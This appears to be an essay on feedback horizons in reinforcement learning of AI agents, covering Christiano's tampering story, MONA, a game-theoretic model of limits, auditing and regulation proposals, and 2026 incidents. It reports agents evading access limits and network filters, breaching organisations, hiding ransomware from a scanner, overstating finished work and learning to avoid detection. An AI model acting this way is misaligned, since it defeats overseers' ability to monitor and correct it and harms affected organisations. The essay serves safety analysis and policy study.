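2. Weeks later, the business discovers some of this, perhaps because customers have stopped coming back.
3. It labels those cases as bad behaviour and trains on them. The training reward now depends on what people found out weeks after the code ran.
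4. The system may learn not to tamper. Or it may learn not to tamper in any way that people will later discover, which gives it a reason to care about events far beyond the first hour.

The business in this story ends up training on long horizons without anyone deciding to. It only wants to fix a fault, and a few labelled cases cost very little compared with running 10,000 shops for a year. The limits on late feedback described earlier, such as the number of rounds that fit in a year, would do little to prevent this. In 2022 Christiano's "wild" guess was a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the same techniques.

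Others in the discussion objected that tampering would hurt the business using the system, so the business would have a reason to fix the problem properly. Christiano agreed that tampering would probably cost money, but thought this might only make the quick repair more attractive, since retraining a capable model can usually remove any fault common enough to affect profits. The business would see the fault disappear whether the system had stopped tampering or had become better at hiding it.

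Barak's answer was to keep training separate from use. He pictured the AI system as a consultant with thousands of years of experience, hired for one project and learning little on the job. By the essay's figures, a worker takes in about 2 million tokens a year, so a trillion tokens of training data equals about 500,000 years of work. (The essay gives 5 million, apparently an arithmetic error.) On this view, a few months of results from one business add almost nothing. Christiano replied that if the system behaved worse in real use than in training, the business would have good reason to train it further on that use.

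### From graded steps to checked answers

Developers have already changed how they reward reasoning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label about 800,000 steps in solutions to mathematics problems. They trained one model to score solutions using these labels and another using only whether the final answer was correct. When choosing among many solutions to a new problem, the model trained on steps picked a correct one 78% of the time, compared with 72% for the model trained on final answers.

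Less than two years later, DeepSeek took the opposite approach with its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (2025). In the main reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, the reward depended mostly on whether the final answer was right and partly on its format. DeepSeek had tried scoring the reasoning steps, but reported that steps were hard to define and hard to check, and that the model could too easily exploit a learned scorer.

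DeepSeek's success with outcome feedback doesn't contradict the result from Lightman and colleagues. They tested how well a scorer picks among finished solutions, whereas DeepSeek trained a model to write them. Outcome feedback was also cheaper in mathematics, because a program can check millions of final answers, while step-by-step feedback requires people to read each solution in full.

DeepSeek's program compared each answer with a known one as soon as the model finished writing, so the feedback horizon was only as long as the attempt. The change shows that developers will give up supervising individual steps when they can reliably check the result, but not that they will wait months to get it.

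Some researchers have since brought back step-level rewards. *FaithMed* and *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration*, both described earlier, added them to the reward for the final result. This helps with credit assignment but doesn't shorten the horizon.

### "A week or a month at most"

Developers publish little about how many hours or days their training episodes last. Academic papers usually count turns instead. For example, the research agent in *Long-MDR* builds up to 75 turns.

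Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that developers are not going to do reinforcement learning over one-year attempts, and that "maybe" they will do it "over a week or a month at most". Wiblin, the host, recorded the interview in December 2025, and it was published in June 2026. Shah stressed that he was giving his own opinions and not Google's. A shorter, more widely circulated version says that developers already train on attempts lasting a week at most. That version comes from Wiblin's episode description, which presents Shah's hedged forecast as current practice.

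The forecast is plausible because training on week-long tasks allows at most 52 rounds of learning a year if each round has to wait for the last. At that rate, the 532 rounds in the generous estimate used earlier would take about ten years. A developer could therefore use week-long attempts to improve a model that was already capable, but not to train one from scratch.

Shah used the figure in an argument about safety. If training accidentally rewards deception over a week, he thinks we should expect by default a model that cheats to get a high score by the end of the week. Taking over the world would require a much longer-term goal. He accepts that short-term cheating might generalise into something more ambitious. His argument gets weaker as episodes get longer, so it matters whether competition pushes developers to train on episodes longer than a week.

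### OpenAI's long-running model

A month and a half after the interview came out, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), about an internal model it had designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It had also found a better way to train a small language model in a public contest. At least six later record-breaking entries cited its method, which is some outside evidence of its ability.

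The same persistence caused trouble. Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, and in some cases it got around limits on what it could reach or where it could send its work. OpenAI noticed this during limited internal use and paused access to the model because its existing tests had missed the problem.

OpenAI then made several changes before it restored limited access:

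- It built new tests from the failures it had seen.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long attempts, because its models had been getting worse at this as attempts went on.
- It added a monitor that reviews everything the model has done so far, instead of one action at a time, and can pause the session and alert the user.
- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model was doing.

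OpenAI, describing its own product, reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour when it replayed a small set of the earlier situations. It judged everything they missed to be of low severity, and says it had seen no serious evasion in the several weeks since it restored access.

OpenAI writes that such a model's actions may unfold over "hours, days, or even weeks". This describes the model in use, and OpenAI doesn't give the length of any training episode. So even alongside Shah's forecast, the phrase doesn't show that OpenAI already trains over attempts longer than a week. The model could have learned to persist from attempts lasting a few hours, then kept working in the same way for days.

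Both of the model's published successes are also quick to check compared with the work they took. Mathematicians can check a disproof soon after they receive it, and anyone can rerun the contest entry. These successes are good evidence that developers see value in longer tasks, but they don't show that OpenAI needed results from long after the work was done.

The repairs also show how safety work could lengthen the feedback horizon, much as in Christiano's story about the website. Each of a model's actions can look acceptable while the whole sequence has a result nobody would have approved, so OpenAI's monitor had to judge whole sequences. OpenAI describes the monitor as a safeguard during use, not as a source of reward. But if a developer also trained on the monitor's verdicts, an early action could lose reward because of what the model did days later.

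### The case for learning from the world

The strongest public argument for longer feedback comes from Silver and Sutton, two leading figures in reinforcement learning. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) proposes that agents should learn from a continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, instead of from short, separate conversations. A health assistant could follow someone's sleep and diet for many months, and a scientific agent could plan experiments, watch the results and adjust. The agent might take steps that bring no immediate benefit, or even do some harm, as long as they help in the long run.

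They also want to replace what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an action before anyone has seen its consequences. This is the same as approval. They argue that it puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the agent can't discover strategies the expert undervalues.

There is a ceiling, but it is probably higher than they suggest. An agent trained on approval can still find strategies that the overseer recognises as good but would never have thought of, as Farquhar and colleagues showed for agents whose approval comes from an expert. But it can't learn ideas this way if they look bad in advance to everyone who judges them.

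Silver and Sutton call a reward *grounded* when it comes from the consequences of the agent's actions. Grounded rewards can arrive soon after the action. The table lists some of their examples and adds rough waiting times estimated for this comparison.

| Grounded reward | Rough wait |
|---|---|
| Whether the user found the cake tasty | An hour or two |
| How long the user slept | One night |
| A new material's strength in a simulator | Hours or days |
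| The user's result in a Spanish exam | Months |
| Carbon dioxide levels | Years |

A developer could adopt most of this programme with feedback that arrives within days. The essay's evidence also comes mainly from fast feedback. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics, started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself. In both cases the agent got past the limits of human examples, but a computer could check very quickly whether it had succeeded. The essay describes no comparable success where feedback took months.

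Silver and Sutton call for better ways to estimate an action's value from an unfinished stream of experience, so that the agent can learn before the final result is in. They also note that new drugs still need lengthy trials, and suggest that such delays could naturally slow AI's improvement of itself.

They also accept some of the safety drawbacks. An agent that acts for long periods gives people fewer chances to intervene. But they hope that users' feedback could correct a badly chosen reward before it does much damage, as people change a target when they see others gaming it. For the refund scheme, this would require somebody to notice the refunds, whereas short feedback was attractive because it didn't depend on anyone noticing them.

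Silver led reinforcement learning at DeepMind when the essay came out, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, so the essay is a developer's view of where the field should go.

### Work that looks finished

Customers may give developers a more ordinary reason to train on later results. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes its author's experience of giving large, difficult tasks to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models often stopped early and claimed to have finished, played down problems, or produced work that looked better than it was. The user would think the project was going well and find out later how little the model had achieved.

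Asking another copy of the model to review the work helped, but not reliably. Some reports also misled the reviewers, who could rate attempts that involved cheating above honest ones because they looked more successful. The author suspects that the models learned this behavior from training tasks that are hard to grade. The evidence is mostly one person's experience with models that are no longer the newest, on tasks chosen to push them to their limits.

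If that diagnosis is right, judging work too early costs AI companies sales, because a customer who discovers a week later that the work only looked good is less likely to pay for more. Redwood Research expects companies to respond by training on real use, or on environments based on it, possibly including long real-world projects. Such training could reward work that holds up, but it could also reward cheating that takes longer to discover. This is a forecast, and the essay doesn't claim that companies already train this way.

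Developers have other ways to fix the problem. A Redwood Research author mentions better labels for work that people can check fairly easily, AI assistance for human judges, and training methods that carry good habits over to harder tasks. The author thought there was a 70% chance that these faults would become much less common on similar tasks within a year, but expected them to persist on work that even experts find hard to judge.

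For most commercial work, then, competition probably pulls developers toward results that arrive within days or a few weeks. That is enough time to learn whether software keeps running, whether a customer accepts a report, or whether an analysis holds up when rechecked, and a developer can still fit in dozens of rounds a year. A developer considering year-long rounds has all these cheaper ways to improve the agent instead. A business that already keeps its agent's records for a year could add those late results to its training at little extra cost, even if no developer would design a training programme around them.

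## Would a limit on feedback horizons survive competition?

A developer who thinks feedback over weeks or months is too dangerous can refuse to use it. Several developers could also agree on a limit, for example that nothing learned more than a day after an action may change that action's training reward. Each would then be tempted to break the limit and would want to know whether the others had.

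### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers sell agents that run businesses, and each earns 50 (an illustrative number, like those below) while both train with short feedback horizons. If one switches to longer horizons, its agent becomes more capable and the developer takes 10 from its rival. But the agent also learns more multi-step reward hacks, which cost the developer 4. They also cost the rival another 3, perhaps because customers lose trust in all such agents.

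| | B stays short | B switches |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays short** | A earns 50, B earns 50 | A earns 37, B earns 56 |
| **A switches** | A earns 56, B earns 37 | A earns 43, B earns 43 |

A earns 6 more by switching whatever B does. If B doesn't switch, A gets 56 instead of 50, and if B does, A gets 43 instead of 37. B is in the same position, so both switch. The two gains of 10 then cancel out, and each developer ends up with 43, down from 50. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

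Let $g$ be what a switcher takes from its rival, $c$ what its own failures cost it, and $h$ the harm they do to the rival. Switching pays whenever

$$g > c$$

and once both have switched, each earns $50 - c - h$. The harm to the rival doesn't appear in the condition. It could be 30 instead of 3, and both developers would still switch.

Research can reduce the gain from switching to long horizons. If decomposition or good forecasts made short-horizon agents almost as capable as long-horizon ones, switching might take only 3 from the rival. A lone switcher would then earn 49 and its rival 44, and both would earn 43 if both switched. Each developer would do better by keeping short horizons whatever the other did, even without an agreement. Evidence on splitting up tasks suggests that the gain is probably small for work like translating Bun, where tests already exist, and larger for running a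 business.

Whether a limit survives also depends on where it is set. Suppose a developer takes 10 from its rival by moving from one day of feedback to one week, takes only 3 more by moving from one week to one year, and loses 4 to failures at each step. Developers would then break a one-day limit but have no reason to break a one-week limit. If competition mostly rewards feedback within days or weeks, a limit of about a month has a much better chance of surviving than a limit of an hour.

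In the game, everything a switcher gains comes from its rival. But longer feedback might also let agents do work that nobody could buy before. If that brought each developer 8 in new revenue, both would earn 51 after switching, and the limit would cost them money. The case for keeping it would then depend on harm to people outside the game, which the payoffs don't include.

### Watching the rival

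Real developers compete for years, so each can respond to what the other does. Suppose they play the original game every quarter, and each stays short until it catches the other switching, then switches for good. A developer that breaks the limit earns 6 extra each quarter until its rival notices, and loses 7 each quarter after that. Let $w$ be how much it values next quarter's money compared with this quarter's, and $n$ the number of quarters before the rival notices. Keeping to the limit pays if

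$$w^n \ge \frac{6}{13} \approx 0.46$$

If the rival notices a violation after one quarter, even a developer that values next quarter's money half as much as this quarter's ($w = 0.5$) will keep to the limit. If the rival takes a year to notice, $w$ must be at least 0.82, and if it takes three years, at least 0.94. A company that expects the race to be over by then may not value later money that highly. So an agreement can last without any authority to enforce it, but only if developers can detect violations fairly quickly.

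Expectations matter more if a developer doesn't benefit from switching alone. Suppose a lone switcher's payoff were 49 instead of 56, with the other payoffs unchanged. Each developer would then keep short horizons if it expected the other to, and otherwise switch.

Tallinn and Ngo, in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, discuss the related question of whether developers will build fully autonomous systems. They say the main reason to expect this is competitive advantage, because a system that doesn't wait for human decisions can act faster. High-frequency trading already shows this on a small scale. But they also cite Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh's point that AI races are partly self-fulfilling. Tallinn and Ngo propose that developers instead aim to build delegates that carry out requests and have no lasting goals outside them.

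Changing what people expect could help in the version of the game where a lone switcher earns 49, but not in the original, because switching is the better choice there even against a rival that is certain to hold back.

### Late corrections

A developer can also break a limit unintentionally. In Christiano's story about the website, the business did so when it discovered tampering weeks after it happened and then trained on it. Christiano compared this to overfitting. The business wants a system that does nothing bad, but it trains on whether anybody eventually noticed something bad, so the system may learn to avoid being noticed instead.

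He added that this could happen even if the business never trained on the late discoveries. Suppose 95 of 100 agents have short-term goals and tamper whenever it helps them within the hour. The other five have long-term goals and don't tamper while anyone might find out. To put numbers on his example, suppose each review catches 60% of the remaining tamperers and the business retires them.

| Reviews completed | Agents that tamper now | Agents that hold back | Share that hold back |
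|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 5 | 5% |
| 1 | 38 | 5 | 12% |
| 2 | 15 | 5 | 25% |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 45% |

The feedback horizon is still an hour, because no late result changed the reward for any action. But late results decided which agents stayed in use. Few businesses will keep a hundred agents with different goals, though a developer that chooses between model versions by their results over several months is selecting in the same way. A limit that covers only training rewards wouldn't prevent this selection.

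Farquhar and colleagues give a similar example involving a monitor. An agent trained to make money on a computer discovers it can email ransomware to people. Nobody expected this, but a routine scan of outgoing code catches it. If the developer penalises the agent whenever the scanner raises an alarm, ordinary reinforcement learning may teach it to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. MONA gives the agent no reason to compress the code, because doing so doesn't look useful to the overseer. They compare this to antibiotic resistance, since training against a weak monitor selects for behaviour the monitor can't detect.

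The MONA loan experiment provides little evidence for this kind of selection, because the agent hid nationality even in the run that reversed the monitor's score. Christiano's version, in which corrections arrive weeks later, is still a thought experiment.

### Who pays for the failures?

In the 2022 debate, one participant doubted that businesses would let the problem grow, because they would suffer from it themselves. Fossil fuels are hard to give up because almost all the harm falls on people other than the emitter. To the participant, using a misaligned agent seemed more like employing a dishonest member of staff or keeping shoddy accounts, which companies spend a lot of money to avoid. A business would ignore the risk only if tampering were so well hidden that managers expected it never to affect their profits, and hiding it that well seemed difficult even for a superhuman system.

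In the game, this corresponds to a large $c$. If a switcher's own failures cost it 12 instead of 4, switching would lose it money, and each developer would keep to the limit out of self-interest.

Another participant replied that businesses could remove the visible failures without fixing their cause. For example, somebody might notice that punishing an agent for accounting fraud seems to stop the fraud. Regulators might then require every developer to do this, and reported failures would fall. Some agents might only have learned to look honest, but each business would still have more reason to use the standard remedy than to investigate why the fraud happened. On this view, the worst harm would come later and fall on everybody.

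Christiano thought businesses would probably adopt a proper solution if an easy one existed. If not, he expected strong pressure to use the quick repair. Organisations willing to accept it would gain an advantage, and others would argue that if they didn't use it, somebody else would.

The game shows why a quick repair matters. With a gain of 3 and a cost of 4, both developers keep short horizons. If training on late reports removes most of the visible failures, the cost might fall to 1, and a developer that switched alone would earn 52. The repair would then remove the developers' reason to keep the limit, while the harm to everyone else may be as large as before.

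Developers may also underestimate the harm from training without a limit on feedback horizons. In an online discussion of MONA, a co-author described a coding agent that learns to leave out error checks because this makes programs run faster. Errors appear once the programs are in use, and the team attributes them to the difficulty of anticipating everything. An agent trained with MONA wouldn't learn this habit, and the team might notice that the agent's code caused fewer bugs.

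Suppose a developer in the game blames half of its failures on bad luck, so it counts a loss of 4 as 2. With a gain of 3, it expects to earn 51 by switching but earns 49. Better measurements could therefore help a limit survive, because developers would see how much they lose by breaking it. The person who raised the question expected developers to keep patching failures one at a time without noticing their common cause.

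Liability is the obvious legal remedy, since it makes developers pay for harm to others. Compensating the rival for its loss of 3 would raise the switcher's cost to 7, still below its original gain of 10. The switcher would have a reason to keep its feedback horizon short only if it also had to pay more than 3 for harm to the public. Making it pay is difficult when the harm appears years later, or when nobody can trace the harm to how an agent was trained.

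### What an auditor would need to see

To enforce a one-day limit, an auditor needs two dates for every action that training rewarded or punished: when the agent acted, and when the latest information behind the score became available. Comparing them is easy, but getting an honest second date is not, because late information can influence training in several ways:

- *Labelled incidents*: a customer complains in June about something the agent did in March, and the case goes into July's training data as an undated example of bad behaviour.
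- *Updated forecasts*: the developer retrains the model that scores the agent's proposals, using last year's profits.
- *Better-informed overseers*: the people who judge this month's proposals have heard how last month's turned out.
- *Choice of version*: the developer trains several agents on daily feedback and keeps the one whose customers are still paying after six months.

Only the labelled complaint clearly breaks the rule. A developer could hardly avoid the others and still learn from experience. The rule therefore has to let a better-informed overseer score new actions but forbid anyone to rescore old ones. But an index that a developer updates every year can reward a hack after a year's delay, as described earlier. So the auditor would also have to check how often the scoring model changes and whether its new data include the agent's own results.

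An outsider can check the amount of computation used in training far more easily than the feedback horizon. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) describes a common rule of thumb for estimating it, which is 6 times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives about $4 \times 10^{25}$ operations. Large training runs also require many chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide.

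Late feedback can be very hard to detect by comparison. If a developer of a model that size added 1,000 labelled incidents of 10,000 tokens each, they would make up less than a millionth of its training data. Measuring the length of training attempts wouldn't reveal them either, because each incident might be an hour's work that somebody relabelled six months later.

In the same online discussion of MONA, a reader suggested that developers might disclose enough about their training for outsiders to tell whether a failure came from long-term optimisation. The MONA author doubted this would work, because it would require a drastic increase in openness, which would conflict with security, efforts to stop dangerous methods spreading, and commercial secrecy. He made an exception for extensive disclosure to very few people. An auditor would therefore probably have to work inside the company.

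Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, suggest measuring the finished model instead of its training. A *probe* is a simple program that estimates a property from a model's internal activity. They propose three probes:

- *Preference rigidity*: how consistently the model keeps the same preferences across tasks.
- *Independent operation*: how far it proceeds without asking people for guidance.
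- *Goal persistence*: how hard it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles.

The developer could also use the probes to turn each property up or down while the model runs. Regulators could set a maximum score for each kind of work, and insurers could charge more for models that score higher.

This would avoid the problem of the missing dates, since it wouldn't matter how the model came to be persistent. But Boddy and Joseph haven't tested the idea, and goal persistence isn't the same as caring about the distant future. An agent that tries forty ways to finish a job by tonight is persistent even if it cares about nothing later, and an agent that delays refunds in March to improve December's accounts may not need persistence, because it may meet no obstacles. Customers also pay for persistence, so a cap on it would face the same competitive pressure as a limit on feedback horizons.

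### Too early to use, and perhaps too late

Farquhar and colleagues, who invented MONA, advise against training current systems with it because these systems are still too weak and their uses too low-stakes to justify the loss of capability. They recommend more monitoring first, except for safety properties so important that even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. They expect MONA to become necessary once important reward hacks are likely to escape detection, or once agents can prevent people from correcting them. They would treat an agent's ability to copy itself as a warning sign.

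That paper came out in early 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems and got around restrictions on their internet access. "Relatively low-stakes" is now harder to defend, although people did detect these failures, as the authors expected monitoring to do for a time.

The MONA author in the online discussion thought that a developer who waited until serious problems appeared to try the method would get poor results, mainly because nobody there would have practised giving good far-sighted approval. The developer would then gain the most from switching back to longer feedback just when the limit was most needed. A developer could reduce that risk by practising now on a few products where a small loss of capability doesn't matter.

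### A ban on long-term planners

A more ambitious proposal would restrict agents by how far ahead they plan. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, argue that governments should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable *long-term planning agents* and should tightly control the resources needed to build them. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI, co-wrote the paper.

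Michael Cohen, the lead author, explained the proposal in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy. A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to favour those it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time. His main example is reinforcement learning over long horizons. Cohen reasons that a very advanced agent of this kind would be good at maximising its reward, and that the surest way to do so is to seize control of how people provide the reward and remove anyone who might interfere.

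He thinks testing can't rule this out. An agent given a real opportunity to escape may succeed, and a fake opportunity works as a test only until an agent recognises it. Years of good results from weaker agents would be no evidence of how the first agent to recognise it would behave. Models already recognise some tests, as one did with Vending-Bench. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from Cohen's research centre at Berkeley, stresses that governments would therefore have to act before problems arise.

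Under the proposal, regulators would list the capabilities an agent would need to escape human control, then estimate the resources required to train such an agent. Cohen suggested a threshold for training computation as a crude measure, without settling on a number. He would exempt systems that purely imitate people. For other countries, he suggested signing treaties with compliance checks or restricting access to the necessary hardware.

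Cohen accepts that the ban would cover some harmless agents, because nobody can yet define precisely which agents are dangerous. He hopes research will narrow the category of banned agents but doesn't think governments can wait for it.

The exemption for imitators is also much less useful than it was. In 2024, Cohen described language models as technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones whose strength came from imitating human text. Developers have since put much more effort into reinforcement learning, so few leading agents would qualify as pure imitators.

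Osogami supports the aim but objects to a threshold based on training computation, because an agent can also become more capable by using more computation while it works, which the threshold doesn't count. And if an agent keeps learning in use, it isn't clear when training ends.

Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent can take in a row without human involvement, however the developer trained it. In its simplest form, his rule allows sequences of $T$ actions once people know from experience that sequences of $T-1$ actions carry very little risk. This is easier to check than a feedback horizon, because anyone with the agent's log can see what it did. But the rule depends on experience with shorter sequences being a good guide to longer ones, and Osogami himself mentions agents that might behave harmlessly until a chosen date. The rule would also forbid the long unattended work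 that customers increasingly want.

Cohen's short argument also assumes that an agent trained to maximise reward will want reward. The gold-coin agent described earlier shows that training can produce other goals. That possibility doesn't make agents trained this way safe, but it weakens the prediction that they will try to seize control of their reward.

Cohen and colleagues define long-term planning agents by what an agent plans for, which creates a difficulty for a limit on feedback horizons. A MONA agent has a feedback horizon of zero, but its developer may well have designed it to prefer plans whose benefits come in December. It could therefore count as a long-term planning agent even though its training removes the incentive Cohen worries about most. A regulator who cared about that incentive would want to treat the MONA agent more leniently than an agent trained on year-end profit.

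Cohen has also designed an agent whose physical surroundings keep its horizon short. It talks to a person in a sealed room, and the episode ends when the person presses the button that opens the door. The agent may understand the world outside, but nothing it causes there can affect its reward. Inspecting the room and the button would be much easier than tracing millions of labels. However, Cohen acknowledges that such an agent couldn't interact quickly with the economy, and his interviewer, Jakub Kraus, expected business pressure to favour AI without this constraint.

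### Pauses and pledges in 2026

Developers restrained themselves in several ways in 2026, and these episodes give some idea of how a limit might fare. But in February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits the logic of the game, since a developer that is well ahead loses little by holding back, while one in a close race may lose its customers.

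By the summer, developers were pausing some training anyway. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI writes in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and postponed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, and the company announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

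In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had bypassed a network filter during training and queried an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites. Later that month, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope.

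So developers will sometimes stop without waiting for their rivals. But they did so after public, embarrassing failures, when they suddenly had more to lose by carrying on. The summer pauses also lasted only weeks. A limit on feedback horizons would have to last for years, and its main purpose is to prevent failures that nobody has noticed.

A pause might even lead to longer feedback horizons. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. After an incident, a developer has detailed records of what its agents did and what investigators later discovered, and training on those records is an obvious way to correct the agents' behavior. If the investigation took a month, that training would use feedback that took a month to arrive.

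Developers and governments also tried to act together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a co-inventor of iterated amplification, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to the Indian news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down.

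On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A few days earlier, the United States had announced a regular dialogue with China and a shared channel for reporting AI incidents. On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported.

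None of the measures described in these reports limits feedback horizons or requires developers to disclose them. The evaluators come closest to being useful, because a company might share the details of its training with a very small group, and they could be that group. An evaluator with enough access could ask when the agent acted and when the information behind its reward arrived. The accord's external auditors could ask the same questions if a company let them see the data.

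Slower progress wouldn't necessarily help a limit survive. It would make the race less urgent, so developers could more easily hold back. But models would also become obsolete more slowly, which would weaken one obstacle to training on year-end profit. If each model stayed in use for three or four years, its developer would have time to collect those results and train on them.
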